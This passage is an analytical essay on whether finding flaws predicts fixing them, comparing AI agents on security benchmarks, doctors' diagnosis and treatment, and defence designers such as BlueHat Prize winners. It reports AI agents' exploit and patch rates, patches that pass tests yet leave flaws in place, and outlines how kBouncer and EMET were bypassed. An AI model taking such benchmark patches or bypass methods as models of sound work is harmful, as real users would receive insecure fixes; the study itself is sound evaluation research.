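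Both exclusions are reasonable, since neither fault had much to do with skill at finding or fixing flaws. But the same argument could justify excluding more teams. Trail of Bits and Theori dropped out of contention about halfway through, probably because one very large project filled their disks. Team Atlanta's system silently failed on one group of Java projects. With five teams left, the 95% interval around 0.95 already runs from 0.39 to almost 1. Someone who wanted a particular answer could probably find defensible exclusions that produced it.

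Even a precisely estimated r of 0.95 would be weak evidence of a shared skill, because the systems built most of their patches from exploits they had found. A system that found few exploits had few flaws to patch, just as the students in the debugging experiments could fix only the bugs they had located. In the semifinal, a team's patch counted only if the team had its own exploit for the flaw. The organisers reduced this problem in the final by testing patches against every team's exploits, and three of the systems could propose a patch for a flaw they had not managed to exploit.

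The points also hide differences in quality. Trail of Bits and Theori earned almost the same number of points for patches, but 79% of Trail of Bits' patches were correct, compared with 32% of Theori's. Theori's low figure came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. In a contest this lowers the score by a few points, but in a company someone would have to review all those patches.

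### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Zhang, Park and colleagues also tested how hard the flaws in the final were by giving two reference agents a working exploit and a crash report for each one, so neither agent had to find the flaws. The agents were Claude Code, a general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta.

Claude Code produced 53 patches that built, stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests. Human experts reviewed them and found 20 (38%) wrong. They also rejected 26 (46%) of MultiRetrieval's 57 patches.

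Some of these patches left the flaw in place. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, the agents often capped the number of repetitions instead of correcting whatever should have ended the loop. In Mongoose, a networking library, the crash reports listed the original source files, but the build used a single file that combined them. The agents patched the original files and missed the combined one.

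Other fixes stopped the crash but did damage that the tests didn't cover. One gave the edges of decoded images the wrong colours. Another was meant to stop archives from writing files outside their folder, but also changed relative links inside the archives into absolute ones.

Experienced engineers did about as badly. In the experiment with *find* and *grep*, reviewers rejected 35% of the patches that had passed the supplied test.

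*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents' patches for incomplete repairs and then for changes to ordinary behaviour, using 213 tasks in which the correct repair lay outside the functions named in the crash report. The three best agents stopped the original exploit in over 97% of tasks, but only 75–82% of their patches also withstood other inputs that triggered the same flaw. Roughly half still passed when the researchers added checks of how the program behaved on harmless inputs. As with the engineers' patches, changes to ordinary behaviour caused more of the failures than incomplete repairs did.

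A patch for a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, failed in both ways. The compiler sometimes passed on 15 function arguments separately when the rest of the system expected them in one bundle. The program crashed later, when another component tried to open the bundle. An agent added a check where the crash occurred, but similar operations on arrays still crashed because they used a different routine. And if the first argument was a list, the check let it through, and the program treated the list as the bundle and silently continued with the wrong data.

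Attacking each patch before accepting it helps with the first kind of failure. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named "../escape.txt", which would land outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that rejected any file whose path did not begin with that folder's path, such as "/tmp/x/target". An attacker could still write to "/tmp/x/target_EVIL", because that path begins with the same characters. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by including the slash after "target" in the comparison. In 2016 they had understood the weakness and put the check in the right place, but they missed a case an attacker might well have tried.

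Iranmanesh and colleagues had one agent write patches and another attack them, and every successful attack became a requirement for the next patch. They ran this on 101 known vulnerabilities. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a new exploit after the patch had stopped the first one. The final patches blocked 84.7% of attacks that the agents had never seen, compared with 78.1% when Claude Code repaired the same flaws in a single pass. On attacks that the official fix had failed to stop, the final patches blocked 62.5% and Claude Code's blocked 42.1%.

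The two agents presumably did more work on each flaw than Claude Code did in one pass, which could explain some of the gain. As in Zhuo and colleagues' proposal, no single agent has to be good at both tasks.

### How software and budgets change the balance

The models in BountyBench are long out of date, but the results are useful as history because two of the models ran in more than one kind of agent software. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

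| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
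| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Across all eight agents, the correlation between exploit and patch scores is 0.12. It is 0.80 among the five custom agents, which ran different models in the same simple software. The other three agents used commercial coding tools with built-in functions for reading and editing files. All three patched about 90% of the flaws, although their exploit scores ranged from 32.5% to 57.5%.

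The model o3 scored 10 points higher at exploiting flaws and 55 points higher at patching them when it ran in Codex CLI rather than the custom software. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI's file-editing tools helped with patches but didn't particularly help with attacks. o3 also refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI, compared with 0.37% in the custom software. Refusals can make an attack score understate the model's skill.

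The answer also depends on whether the test measures detecting flaws or exploiting them. Across the eight agents, the correlation between detecting and patching is 0.78, far higher than between exploiting and patching. But the best agent detected only five of the 40 flaws and two agents detected none, so one or two lucky finds could change the correlation considerably.

A low spending limit can also make an expensive model look like a good fixer and a poor finder. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents separately on finding flaws in large projects and on patching known flaws with the exploit and crash report supplied. With a limit of $10 per run, Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in 39.7% of tasks and patched 84.1% of the known flaws. Without the limit, it found a flaw in 66.3% of tasks and patched 85.8% of the known ones.

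Among the first five systems that Shi and colleagues tested, discovery and patching were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.07). GPT-5.2-Codex was the best at discovery and the worst at patching. When they later tested three newer models under the same limits, GPT-5.4 was the best at both.

### Spotting a flaw and exploiting it

EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, tests AI agents on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks: reporting the flaws in a set of contracts, removing flaws while keeping the contracts working, and stealing the funds on a simulated blockchain. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the vulnerabilities and fixed 41.5%.

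The agents doing the repairs had to find the flaws first, so their lower scores don't necessarily show that repair is harder than attack. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of flaws when it was told which mechanism was broken. The exploit task also used a smaller, selected group of flaws.

Peng and colleagues left repair out of their tests for this reason, so their results can't show whether finding predicts fixing. But they scored 15 combinations of model, software and settings on both detecting and exploiting flaws, and the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.05. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, came last of 26 at detection and joint fourth of 15 at exploitation. Several of the 15 were the same model with different settings, and most had a single trial, so a moderate true correlation is still possible.

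Spotting a flaw and building a working attack may therefore be fairly separate skills, and either could better predict skill at fixing. In another test, on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release, the best agent identified 65% of the flaws for which it had scores. None of the five agents that attempted the attacks succeeded at any of them.

EVMbench's list of flaws may also contain errors. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, judged that at least four issues the benchmark labels high severity were not exploitable in practice. An agent that correctly ignored them would get a lower detection score.

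### Repair without a diagnosis

CWE-bench, the source of the earlier file server example, has no separate attack score. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave 11 agents a project and a description of who might attack it, but didn't tell them the type, location or number of flaws. Each agent had one hour to find and repair all the flaws without breaking anything. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1% of attempts across the 250 tasks.

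Finding and repairing a flaw is close to a defender's real job, but an agent can fail either by missing the flaw or by repairing it badly, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. We therefore can't use the score to determine whether agents that are better at finding flaws are also better at fixing them.

CWE-bench helps show how much repair scores depend on the test. The 11 agents ranked in much the same order on its 100 public tasks as on its 150 private ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But GLM-5.3, the best of the seven systems at repairing the unpublished flaws, came last on CWE-bench with 42.0%. Qwen3.8 Max, which had earned nothing for repairing those flaws, scored 45.4%. Both models ran in OpenCode on both tests. If scores on one repair test predict scores on another so poorly, scores on an attack test are unlikely to predict either well.

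### What carries over to people

The problems with scoring apply to people too. A company that considers a flaw fixed once the red team's original attack stops working will accept many bad patches, whether an engineer or an AI agent wrote them. Employees' records are also hard to compare because some employees have better tools, more time or easier flaws. Tools made a similar difference for o3, which looked like a far better fixer in Codex CLI than in the custom software.

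The correlations carry over to people much less well. Adding the three newer models in CyberGym-E2E to the five older systems changes r from −0.07 to 0.56, because the newer models are better at both discovery and patching. Reading ability and running speed would correlate for the same reason in a group of children of different ages. Differences in experience could produce a similar correlation among engineers, but a study can compare engineers with similar experience. Finding many independent AI models of the same generation is harder, because a few developers make most of them with similar methods and data.

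AI developers also shape the two skills separately. They can give a model extra practice at coding and train it to refuse attacks, which would raise its repair score and lower its attack score. An engineer might also refuse to attack a system, but would be less likely to refuse halfway through a test set by their employer. Memory is another difference between models and engineers. Shen and colleagues found that, on an older benchmark, about 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the fixes published by the software's developers. Few engineers could have memorised so many fixes, so a model's repair score may partly reflect recall rather than the skill a person would need.

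Most of these agents also started each task with no memory of the flaws they had attacked before, so their scores can't show whether years of attacking systems make someone better at designing defences.

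## Doctors: diagnosis and treatment

The doctor who diagnoses a patient usually also chooses the treatment. Doctors do this throughout their careers, and hospitals and governments record the results for very large numbers of patients. Medicine therefore has far more data than AI safety on whether people who are good at identifying a problem are also good at solving it.

Diagnosis roughly corresponds to finding failure modes, and treatment to designing fixes. But patients usually arrive with a complaint, so the doctor identifies the cause of a failure that somebody has already noticed. Red-teamers often have to discover that there is a failure, which is more like screening people without symptoms for disease.

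Treating a patient differs from fixing an AI system because doctors mostly choose among treatments that other people have invented and tested. With the right diagnosis, they can often look up the recommended drug. Designers of AI mitigations often have to invent one themselves. They may also face an opponent who studies the fix and looks for a way around it, whereas bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug but can't study it.

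A correct diagnosis should therefore help a doctor choose the right treatment more than a correct account of an AI failure helps an engineer design a fix. If doctors often diagnose correctly but treat wrongly, the gap between diagnosing problems and fixing them is probably at least as wide in AI safety. A close link between the two skills in doctors would be weaker evidence about AI safety, because it could depend on having a list of known treatments.

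### Right diagnosis, wrong treatment

The largest study of doctors' and nurses' skill at both diagnosis and treatment used vignettes, in which an interviewer describes a patient and answers the health worker's questions. *The medical competence of health care providers in sub-Saharan Africa* (Daniels, Yi Chang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 16,127 health workers in 11 countries. Each worker saw up to seven cases, including malaria, tuberculosis and diabetes. On average they diagnosed 60% of cases correctly and managed 35% correctly.

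At least 25 of every 100 cases had the right diagnosis but the wrong management, which is at least 42% of the correct diagnoses. These minimums assume that every correctly managed case was also correctly diagnosed.

Daniels and colleagues also scored how thoroughly each worker questioned and examined the patient, excluding diagnosis and management from the score. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher correctly diagnosed about 10 percentage points more cases and correctly managed about 10 points more. Job titles predicted the score poorly, and a third of nurses scored higher than the average doctor in the same country.

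*Human resource challenges in health systems* (Sheffel, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes diagnostic and treatment accuracy as highly correlated among 15,207 health workers in ten African countries. It uses the same World Bank surveys, so it isn't independent confirmation. The workers also ranged from doctors to people with only basic training, and such a wide range of knowledge would tend to produce a high correlation.

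Vignettes measure what people know, which can differ from what they do. Standardised patients are a better test of practice. *Tuberculosis diagnosis and management in the public versus private sector*, a study in Mumbai, describes them as local people trained to present a set illness at a clinic and remember what the provider did. In one of its two cases, the patient has a chronic cough and mentions an earlier, unfinished course of tuberculosis treatment only if asked. A doctor who suspects tuberculosis but doesn't ask will miss this sign of possible drug resistance, which changes the correct management.

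Researchers have used this method widely for tuberculosis. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) drew on 3,086 visits in India, China, Kenya and South Africa. But the main outcome in *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* was correct management as a whole. A provider could fail by not suspecting tuberculosis or by suspecting it and taking the wrong next step, so this measure can't separate the two skills.

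A study of diabetes care in rural China, *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, scored diagnosis and treatment separately. The table compares it with *Providers' knowledge of diagnosis and treatment of tuberculosis using vignettes*, a study in Bihar, India.

| Providers | Correct diagnosis | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Bihar: standard medical degree | 94% | 55% |
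| Bihar: degree in ayurvedic, homeopathic or unani medicine | 77% | 24% |
| Bihar: no qualification | 60% | 16% |
| Rural China: township health centres | 94% | 37% |
| Rural China: village clinics | 66% | 30% |

(The percentages leave out providers who gave no diagnosis or no treatment. In Bihar, a third prescribed nothing, and about half recommended sending the patient to a larger facility.)

In Bihar, better-trained providers did better at both diagnosis and treatment. That would produce a positive correlation between the two skills across the whole group, but training that covered both could explain all of it. In China, the township centres were 28 points better at diagnosis and only 7 points better at treatment. But with 97 visits in all, the 95% interval for the treatment difference runs from about −12 to 26 points, so their advantage in treatment may have been almost as large as their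 advantage in diagnosis.

The Chinese totals also limit how closely correct diagnosis and correct treatment can have been linked. Providers made 74 correct diagnoses and gave 32 correct treatments, so at most 32 of the correct diagnoses can have been followed by correct treatment.

| | Correct treatment | No correct treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 42 | 74 |
| No correct diagnosis | 0 | 23 | 23 |
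| Total | 32 | 65 | 97 |

Even then, the correlation between the two results would be only 0.39, the highest any arrangement could give, and 57% of the correct diagnoses would have led to no correct treatment. However, the result depends heavily on the standard for treatment. The researchers counted 88% of treatments as at least partly correct, so many providers gave some of the right treatment but left something out.

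Some providers also know the right treatment but don't give it. *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness* studied health workers in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Nigeria who had answered the relevant vignettes correctly. Their profession, age, type of facility and, where recorded, training explained less than 4% of the variation in whether they treated real children correctly. Similarly, an engineer who can describe a good fix in an interview may not build it on the job.

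### Choosing an operation and performing it

Few studies report a correlation between two medical skills. *Diagnosing Expertise* (Currie and MacLeod, 2013) does, and it covers 968,748 births in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006, attended by about 1,000 doctors. It measures how well doctors chose which women should have a caesarean separately from how well they performed the operation.

To measure decision-making, Currie and MacLeod first estimated each woman's need for a caesarean from the medical risks on the birth record, such as a breech baby or a previous caesarean. They based the estimate on how often New Jersey doctors as a whole had operated on women with the same risks. They then measured how steeply each doctor's use of caesareans rose with this estimate. The table applies their model to two imaginary women, one with low need and one with high need, and to doctors with the same overall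 tendency to operate.

| How steeply the doctor responds to need | Chance of operating: low need | Chance of operating: high need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (1st percentile) | 24% | 76% |
| 1.03 (average) | 11% | 89% |
| 1.49 (99th percentile) | 5% | 95% |

The less responsive doctors had worse results. This suggests that doctors rarely appeared unresponsive because they knew something important that wasn't on the record, since acting on that knowledge should have made their patients healthier.

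The measure of procedural skill compares each doctor's rate of bad outcomes, such as maternal bleeding or injury to the baby, in very low-risk and very high-risk births. Only 6% of the very low-risk women had caesareans, compared with 89% of the very high-risk women, so a doctor whose results were only slightly worse in the very high-risk group was probably good at the operation. The measure is rough, because a doctor with bad outcomes in 5% of low-risk births and 10% of high-risk births would get the same score as a doctor with 15% and 20%.

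The correlation between decision-making and procedural skill was 0.259, so differences in one accounted for about 7% of the variance in the other. The true correlation may be higher, because both measures are noisy and the group included only licensed doctors, which narrows the range of skill. If each measure had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation without measurement error would be about 0.52. But part of the correlation may come from counting the same bad decisions twice. Doctors who fail to operate on women who need it will have worse results among high-risk births, which would lower both scores.

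Currie and MacLeod also estimated what would happen if doctors improved by one standard deviation on each measure. Women with difficult pregnancies might choose better doctors, which would hide some of the benefit of skill. The researchers therefore used yearly changes in the average skill of the doctors available in each area.

| Improvement of one standard deviation | Caesareans: lower-risk women | Caesareans: higher-risk women | Bad outcomes: lower-risk | Bad outcomes: higher-risk |
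|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | −1.6 points | +1.9 points | −1.3 points | −1.3 points |
| Procedural skill | +1.7 points | +3.0 points | −4.7 points | −7.2 points |

Doctors who made better decisions performed fewer caesareans on women who didn't need them and more on women who did. Procedural skill appears to matter far more for outcomes than decision-making does, but the comparison is unfair because the measure of procedural skill is itself based on bad outcomes. Across all women, the 95% interval for the benefit of better decisions is about 0.1 to 2.5 points.

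In a 2014 draft, Currie and MacLeod called the first measure "diagnostic skill", but it measures the choice of treatment more than the ability to identify a disease, because most of the risks were already recorded. The closest comparison for AI failures is between deciding which mitigation a system needs and implementing it well, which are both parts of fixing. The low correlation suggests that someone who is good at one part of fixing may not be good at the other. Currie and MacLeod suggest that one doctor could decide whether to operate and another could perform the operation.

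### The case for a separate skill of management

David Cook, Jonathan Sherbino and Steven Durning, who study medical education, have argued that deciding what to do for a patient, which they call management reasoning, is a different kind of reasoning from naming the disease. According to *Management reasoning scripts*, it covers treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the use of limited resources, and must take account of the patient's preferences and circumstances.

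*Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* describes a woman with badly controlled diabetes. The medical evidence favours several insulin injections a day, but she lives alone, has little family support and has arthritis so severe that she can't inject herself. The diagnosis is not in doubt, but the doctor still has to find a safe plan that she can carry out, much as someone fixing the file server had to find out about the customer whose old files were on a second disk.

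*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* points out that a diagnosis often starts with one working answer at a particular time, while a treatment needs monitoring and frequent adjustment. Patients also help choose a treatment in a way that they don't help decide which disease they have.

These are good reasons to think that the tasks differ, but they don't show that different people are good at them. Doctors who reason well about diseases might also reason well about patients' lives. Showing that the skills are separate would require evidence that doctors' scores on two management tests agree more closely with each other than with their scores on diagnosis. Examinations could provide this evidence if they scored diagnosis and management separately on enough cases. *Management reasoning scripts* says that research on management reasoning is still limited, and studies often record only the treatment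 decision, not how the doctor reached it.

Management is also harder to score than diagnosis. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis made by physicians* cites Cook and colleagues for the point that it can be very difficult to call a treatment decision "correct" or "best". Two experts may recommend different but reasonable plans for the woman with arthritis. If examiners disagree about the answers, management scores will be less reliable, which lowers their correlation with diagnosis scores.

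According to *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education*, problems with clinical reasoning are a leading reason for sending trainee doctors for extra teaching, and most of that teaching focuses on diagnosis. If diagnosing and choosing treatment are largely separate skills and little transfers between them, this teaching may do little for trainees who diagnose correctly but choose poor treatment plans.

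### Why one case says little about a doctor

Doctors who do well on one case often do poorly on the next. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported this in the 1970s after watching doctors work through simulated cases, and medical educators now call it case specificity. Much of a doctor's skill on a case depends on knowing the particular disease, so a doctor's rank among colleagues changes from case to case.

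Cases also differ in how hard they are for everyone. *Misdiagnosis of obstetrical cases and the clinical and cost consequences to patients*, a study of 103 birth attendants in the Philippines, mostly midwives, found that the rate of misdiagnosis varied with the case. This is different from case specificity, which means that people's ranking changes from case to case, because a hard case that lowers everyone's score equally doesn't affect their ranking.

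The effect on a correlation can be large. If scores on any two cases correlate at *r* on average, a test of *k* cases has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Suppose *r* is 0.2 for both diagnosis and treatment, and the true correlation between the two skills is 0.6. If the diagnosis test and the treatment test use different cases, a study would observe these correlations on average:

| Cases in each test | Reliability of each test | Observed correlation |
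|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Using the same cases for both tests inflates the correlation instead, because a doctor who knows a lot about diabetes will probably both diagnose and treat a diabetic patient well. The studies in Africa, Bihar and rural China all did this. They are good evidence of how often a right diagnosis leads to the right treatment, but weaker evidence of whether good diagnosticians are good at treating diseases in general.

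Likewise, a red-teamer who has made three impressive discoveries, all about browser assistants, has shown skill in only one area. Three successful fixes would be an equally small sample.

### Two trials of help from a language model

If diagnosis and management need different skills, the same assistance might help more with one than with the other. Two randomised trials tested doctors with and without the now obsolete GPT-4.

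*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on written diagnostic cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as ordinary reference sources, and the rest had only the ordinary sources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8.

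The same researchers' second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors five cases and asked them to decide what to do. Experts agreed on the scoring guides in advance. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer on each case.

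GPT-4's effects on management and diagnosis differ by only 4.5 points (95% interval about −2.6 to 11.6), so the trials don't establish that it helped with management but not with diagnosis. The trials also used different doctors, cases and scoring guides, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* warns that the contrast may come from such differences. Neither trial scored the same doctors on both tasks, so they can't show whether the better diagnosticians were also better at management.

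The diagnosis trial is relevant to whether one party's findings help another. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points above the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30). Doctors who could consult it did little or no better than those who could not. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the researchers' possible explanations, such as poor prompts and doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but notes that the trial tested none of them. A red team's report can also fail to help if the engineers who receive it already believe the problem has a different cause.

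### AI systems that diagnose and treat

Two 2026 studies scored language models on both diagnosis and treatment. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones would probably score higher, but the relation between the two scores is still informative.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer and related diseases. In each of three rounds, a model requested information one item at a time, then gave a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis and 58.8% for treatment.

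Across the 32 models, diagnosis and treatment scores have a correlation of 0.64 (95% interval about 0.37 to 0.81), calculated from the published table. General ability could explain much of this, since newer models did better overall. Models that obtained more of the available information also scored higher overall (r = 0.69), and the same test results would help with both diagnosis and treatment.

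Among the ten models with the best overall scores, the correlation between diagnosis and treatment is −0.58. This is probably Berkson's paradox, because the overall score includes both. Much of the negative correlation comes from GPT-5 Mini, which had the best treatment score of all 32 models (70.7%) but a slightly below-average diagnosis score. GPT-5 Mini also marked the answers, including its own. Its marks mostly agreed with a specialist's, but they could still be biased towards its own style of treatment plan.

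The cases also show that a diagnosis can be right but too vague to guide treatment. In one case, 29 models gave a fully correct diagnosis in the first round, but 26 of them no longer earned full marks by the final round. They typically recognised that the patient now had acute myeloid leukaemia but didn't give the exact subtype and risk group, which doctors use to choose a treatment. Similarly, "the assistant obeys text on web pages" correctly describes a failure, but a designer still needs to know which text reaches the model and what the model can do with it.

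*ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on records of real hospital admissions. The models had to question simulated patients, nurses and laboratories before making each decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.40 for diagnosis and 0.13 for management. The correlation between the two scores was 0.76, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.96. Without GPT-5.4, which scored highest on both, the correlation falls to 0.51.

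Across individual stages of the cases, the share of the available facts a model obtained barely correlated with the quality of its decisions (r = 0.08). This doesn't contradict the 0.69 in the blood-cancer study, which compared whole models. A stronger model may both ask better questions and make better decisions, even if extra facts do little to improve any particular decision.

A treatment plan can also fail because of a single omission. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in the sciences, explains that leaving out one contraindication (a reason not to give a drug) often makes the whole plan wrong or dangerous. A fix for a software flaw can fail in the same way if it misses one of 20 unsafe handlers.

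However, the management scores in *ClinEnv* probably understate the models' skill. The models chose the right type of action, such as starting or stopping a drug, in 53–73% of medication decisions, but they rarely named the drug the hospital had used. Lu and colleagues scored each decision by how closely it matched what the patient's doctors had done, so a reasonable alternative could count as a mistake. Scoring AI mitigations by their resemblance to the fix a company chose would also penalise good alternatives. Testing each proposed AI fix directly would avoid that problem, whereas doctors can't test a dozen treatments on the same patient.

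## Careers and teams that moved between attack and defence

Most doctors have to both diagnose and treat, but a security researcher can spend a career attacking systems without designing a defence. Some researchers have done both. Like case reports, their careers show that one person can do both jobs, but not how common that ability is among attackers.

Case reports are also prone to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members who stayed visible. Suppose 200 red-teamers try to design defences and 20 succeed. The 20 give talks, while the other 180 go back to attacking or change jobs, and hardly anyone records that they tried. Someone who heard only the talks would conclude that attackers make good designers. Even the 10% success rate wouldn't show whether attack experience helped, unless it were compared with the rate for similar engineers who had never attacked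 anything.

The published record is also biased in the opposite direction, because researchers who break a well-known defence can publish the result, while those who try and fail usually have nothing to publish. A famous designer's failures may therefore be better documented than their successes.

### The BlueHat Prize

In August 2011 Microsoft asked security researchers to spend less time reporting individual flaws and more time on defences against whole classes of attack. Its BlueHat Prize offered over $250,000 in cash and prizes and drew 20 entries. When it named the three finalists, Microsoft (2012) explained that a panel of its security engineers had scored entries 30% on practicality, 30% on how hard the defence would be to bypass and 40% on impact.

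All three had designed defences against return-oriented programming. Modern systems usually block data from running as code, so an attacker who has corrupted a program's memory can't just insert new instructions and run them. In return-oriented programming, the attacker instead strings together short pieces of code already in the program, using the "return" instruction at the end of each to jump to the next.

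Microsoft gave the top prize of $200,000 to Vasilis Pappas, a PhD student at Columbia University, for kBouncer. Some Intel processors keep a record of a program's most recent jumps, and kBouncer inspects that record for jumps that ordinary code wouldn't make. Ivan Fratric of the University of Zagreb won $50,000 for ROPGuard, which checks for signs of an attack when a program calls certain functions. Jared DeMott won $10,000 for a design that checks whether the addresses a program returns to are safe.

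Fratric had experience finding flaws, since Packet Storm's *Files from Ivan Fratric* lists his work from March 2007. DeMott was known for a course on application security for "hackers and developers". Pappas beat them both, and Microsoft mentioned no earlier attacks by him. Three finalists are far too few to show a pattern, and a comparison would also need the records of the 17 entrants who didn't reach the final.

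Microsoft used Fratric's idea first, adding it to EMET, a tool that protects Windows programs. A Microsoft director called the idea very practical, according to Computerwoche, but Fratric pointed out that being easy to integrate didn't make a defence more effective.

The winning design, kBouncer, lasted about two years before researchers published ways around it. Carlini and Wagner (2014), in *ROP is Still Dangerous*, showed how to disguise real attacks so that it missed them. One weakness was that the processor's record held only the last 16 jumps, so an attacker could push the suspicious ones out by running harmless-looking code just before the check. At the same conference, Davi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2014), in *Stitching the Gadgets*, showed that attackers could get past kBouncer, ROPGuard and EMET 4.1.

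After designing a defence against return-oriented programming, DeMott found a general weakness in EMET, a popular defence. His *Bypassing EMET 4.1* describes a way around each of EMET's five checks for return-oriented programming. In a passage quoted in Dark Reading's *Researchers Bypass Protections In Microsoft's EMET Security Tool*, he argues that determined attackers will get past any protection that runs on equal terms with the malicious code.

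The judges had scored resistance to bypass, but had to estimate it before outside attackers had spent much time on the designs. The prize is therefore better evidence that these people could produce a promising defence than that they could produce a lasting one. A defence that fails after two years may still have been worth deploying if it made attacks harder in the meantime.

Fratric later joined Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. InfoconDB's *Ivan Fratric* describes his work there as browser security and fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. An employer who saw only his job titles might miss that he had designed a defence that Microsoft deployed.

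### Apple's attackers and its memory protection

Apple involved attackers in the design process for a defence, though it may not have asked them to design the defence themselves. Its Memory Integrity Enforcement, which came with the iPhone 17 in 2025, attaches a secret tag to each piece of memory a program is using, and the hardware allows access only to requests that carry the right tag. The tag changes when the system reuses memory that a program has released, so an attacker with an old reference to that memory can't use it.

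According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the company's offensive research team attacked the new protection from 2020 to 2025. They began with theoretical attacks, then tried practical ones in simulation and finally on prototype hardware. They also tried to rebuild attacks that spyware companies had used against earlier iPhones, but couldn't get any of them to work against the new protection, even by substituting new flaws.

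Apple used the attackers' findings to help decide where to deploy the protection. For example, it made the protection available to outside developers of messaging and social media apps, because an attacker can use those apps to reach a particular person.

But much of the design was about performance, because checking tags slows a device down. Apple relied first on software that keeps different types of data apart in memory, and used tags for the smaller pieces that the software couldn't protect by itself. Engineers then had to estimate how many checks the operating system would need and design the chip to handle them. Someone could be excellent at breaking into iPhones without knowing how to do this.

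Apple credits engineers across the company and doesn't say that its offensive researchers designed the system. As with the winning contest teams, the attackers and the designers may have been different people. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how good the protection would have been if the attacking team had been smaller or had joined only at the end.

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt the operating system's kernel memory on Apple's M5 chip, despite the new protection. Apple had evidently not closed every route, even after five years of internal attacks. But its stated aim was to make such attacks much more expensive, and a single exploit doesn't show whether Apple succeeded.

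### Cipher designers who had broken ciphers

Designers' records are easier to compare in cryptography, because public competitions produce a full list of entries and many attacks on them. DFC was one of 15 candidates in the US government's competition for a new encryption standard. Five candidates reached the final in 1999, and each had at least one designer who had already published attacks.

| Finalist | One of its designers | Had published attacks on |
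|---|---|---|
| MARS | Don Coppersmith | RSA encryption with small exponents |
| RC6 | Yiqun Lisa Yin | RC5 |
| Rijndael (the winner) | Joan Daemen | IDEA |
| Serpent | Eli Biham | DES |
| Twofish | David Wagner | A mobile phone cipher |

This supports Schneier's advice to break ciphers before designing them less strongly than it appears to, because at least five of the ten eliminated entries (CAST-256, Crypton, DEAL, DFC and E2) also had a designer with published attacks. If ten of the 15 teams had such a designer, five teams chosen at random would all have one about 8% of the time, and more often if more than ten did. Attack experience could be nearly essential for designing a good cipher and still be little help in choosing among serious entrants, because it was common among them.

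Cryptographers found attacks on the full versions of four of the weakest entries, FROG, LOKI97, MAGENTA and DEAL, and found that many different keys for HPC, another weak entry, encrypted data identically. The attack on DEAL was far from practical, but it mattered in a competition for a standard meant to last for decades. DEAL's designer, Lars Knudsen, was one of the leading codebreakers of the 1990s and co-designed Serpent, a finalist, with two others. His skill at attack can't explain why Serpent did so much better than DEAL.

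### Why Nicholas Carlini attacks

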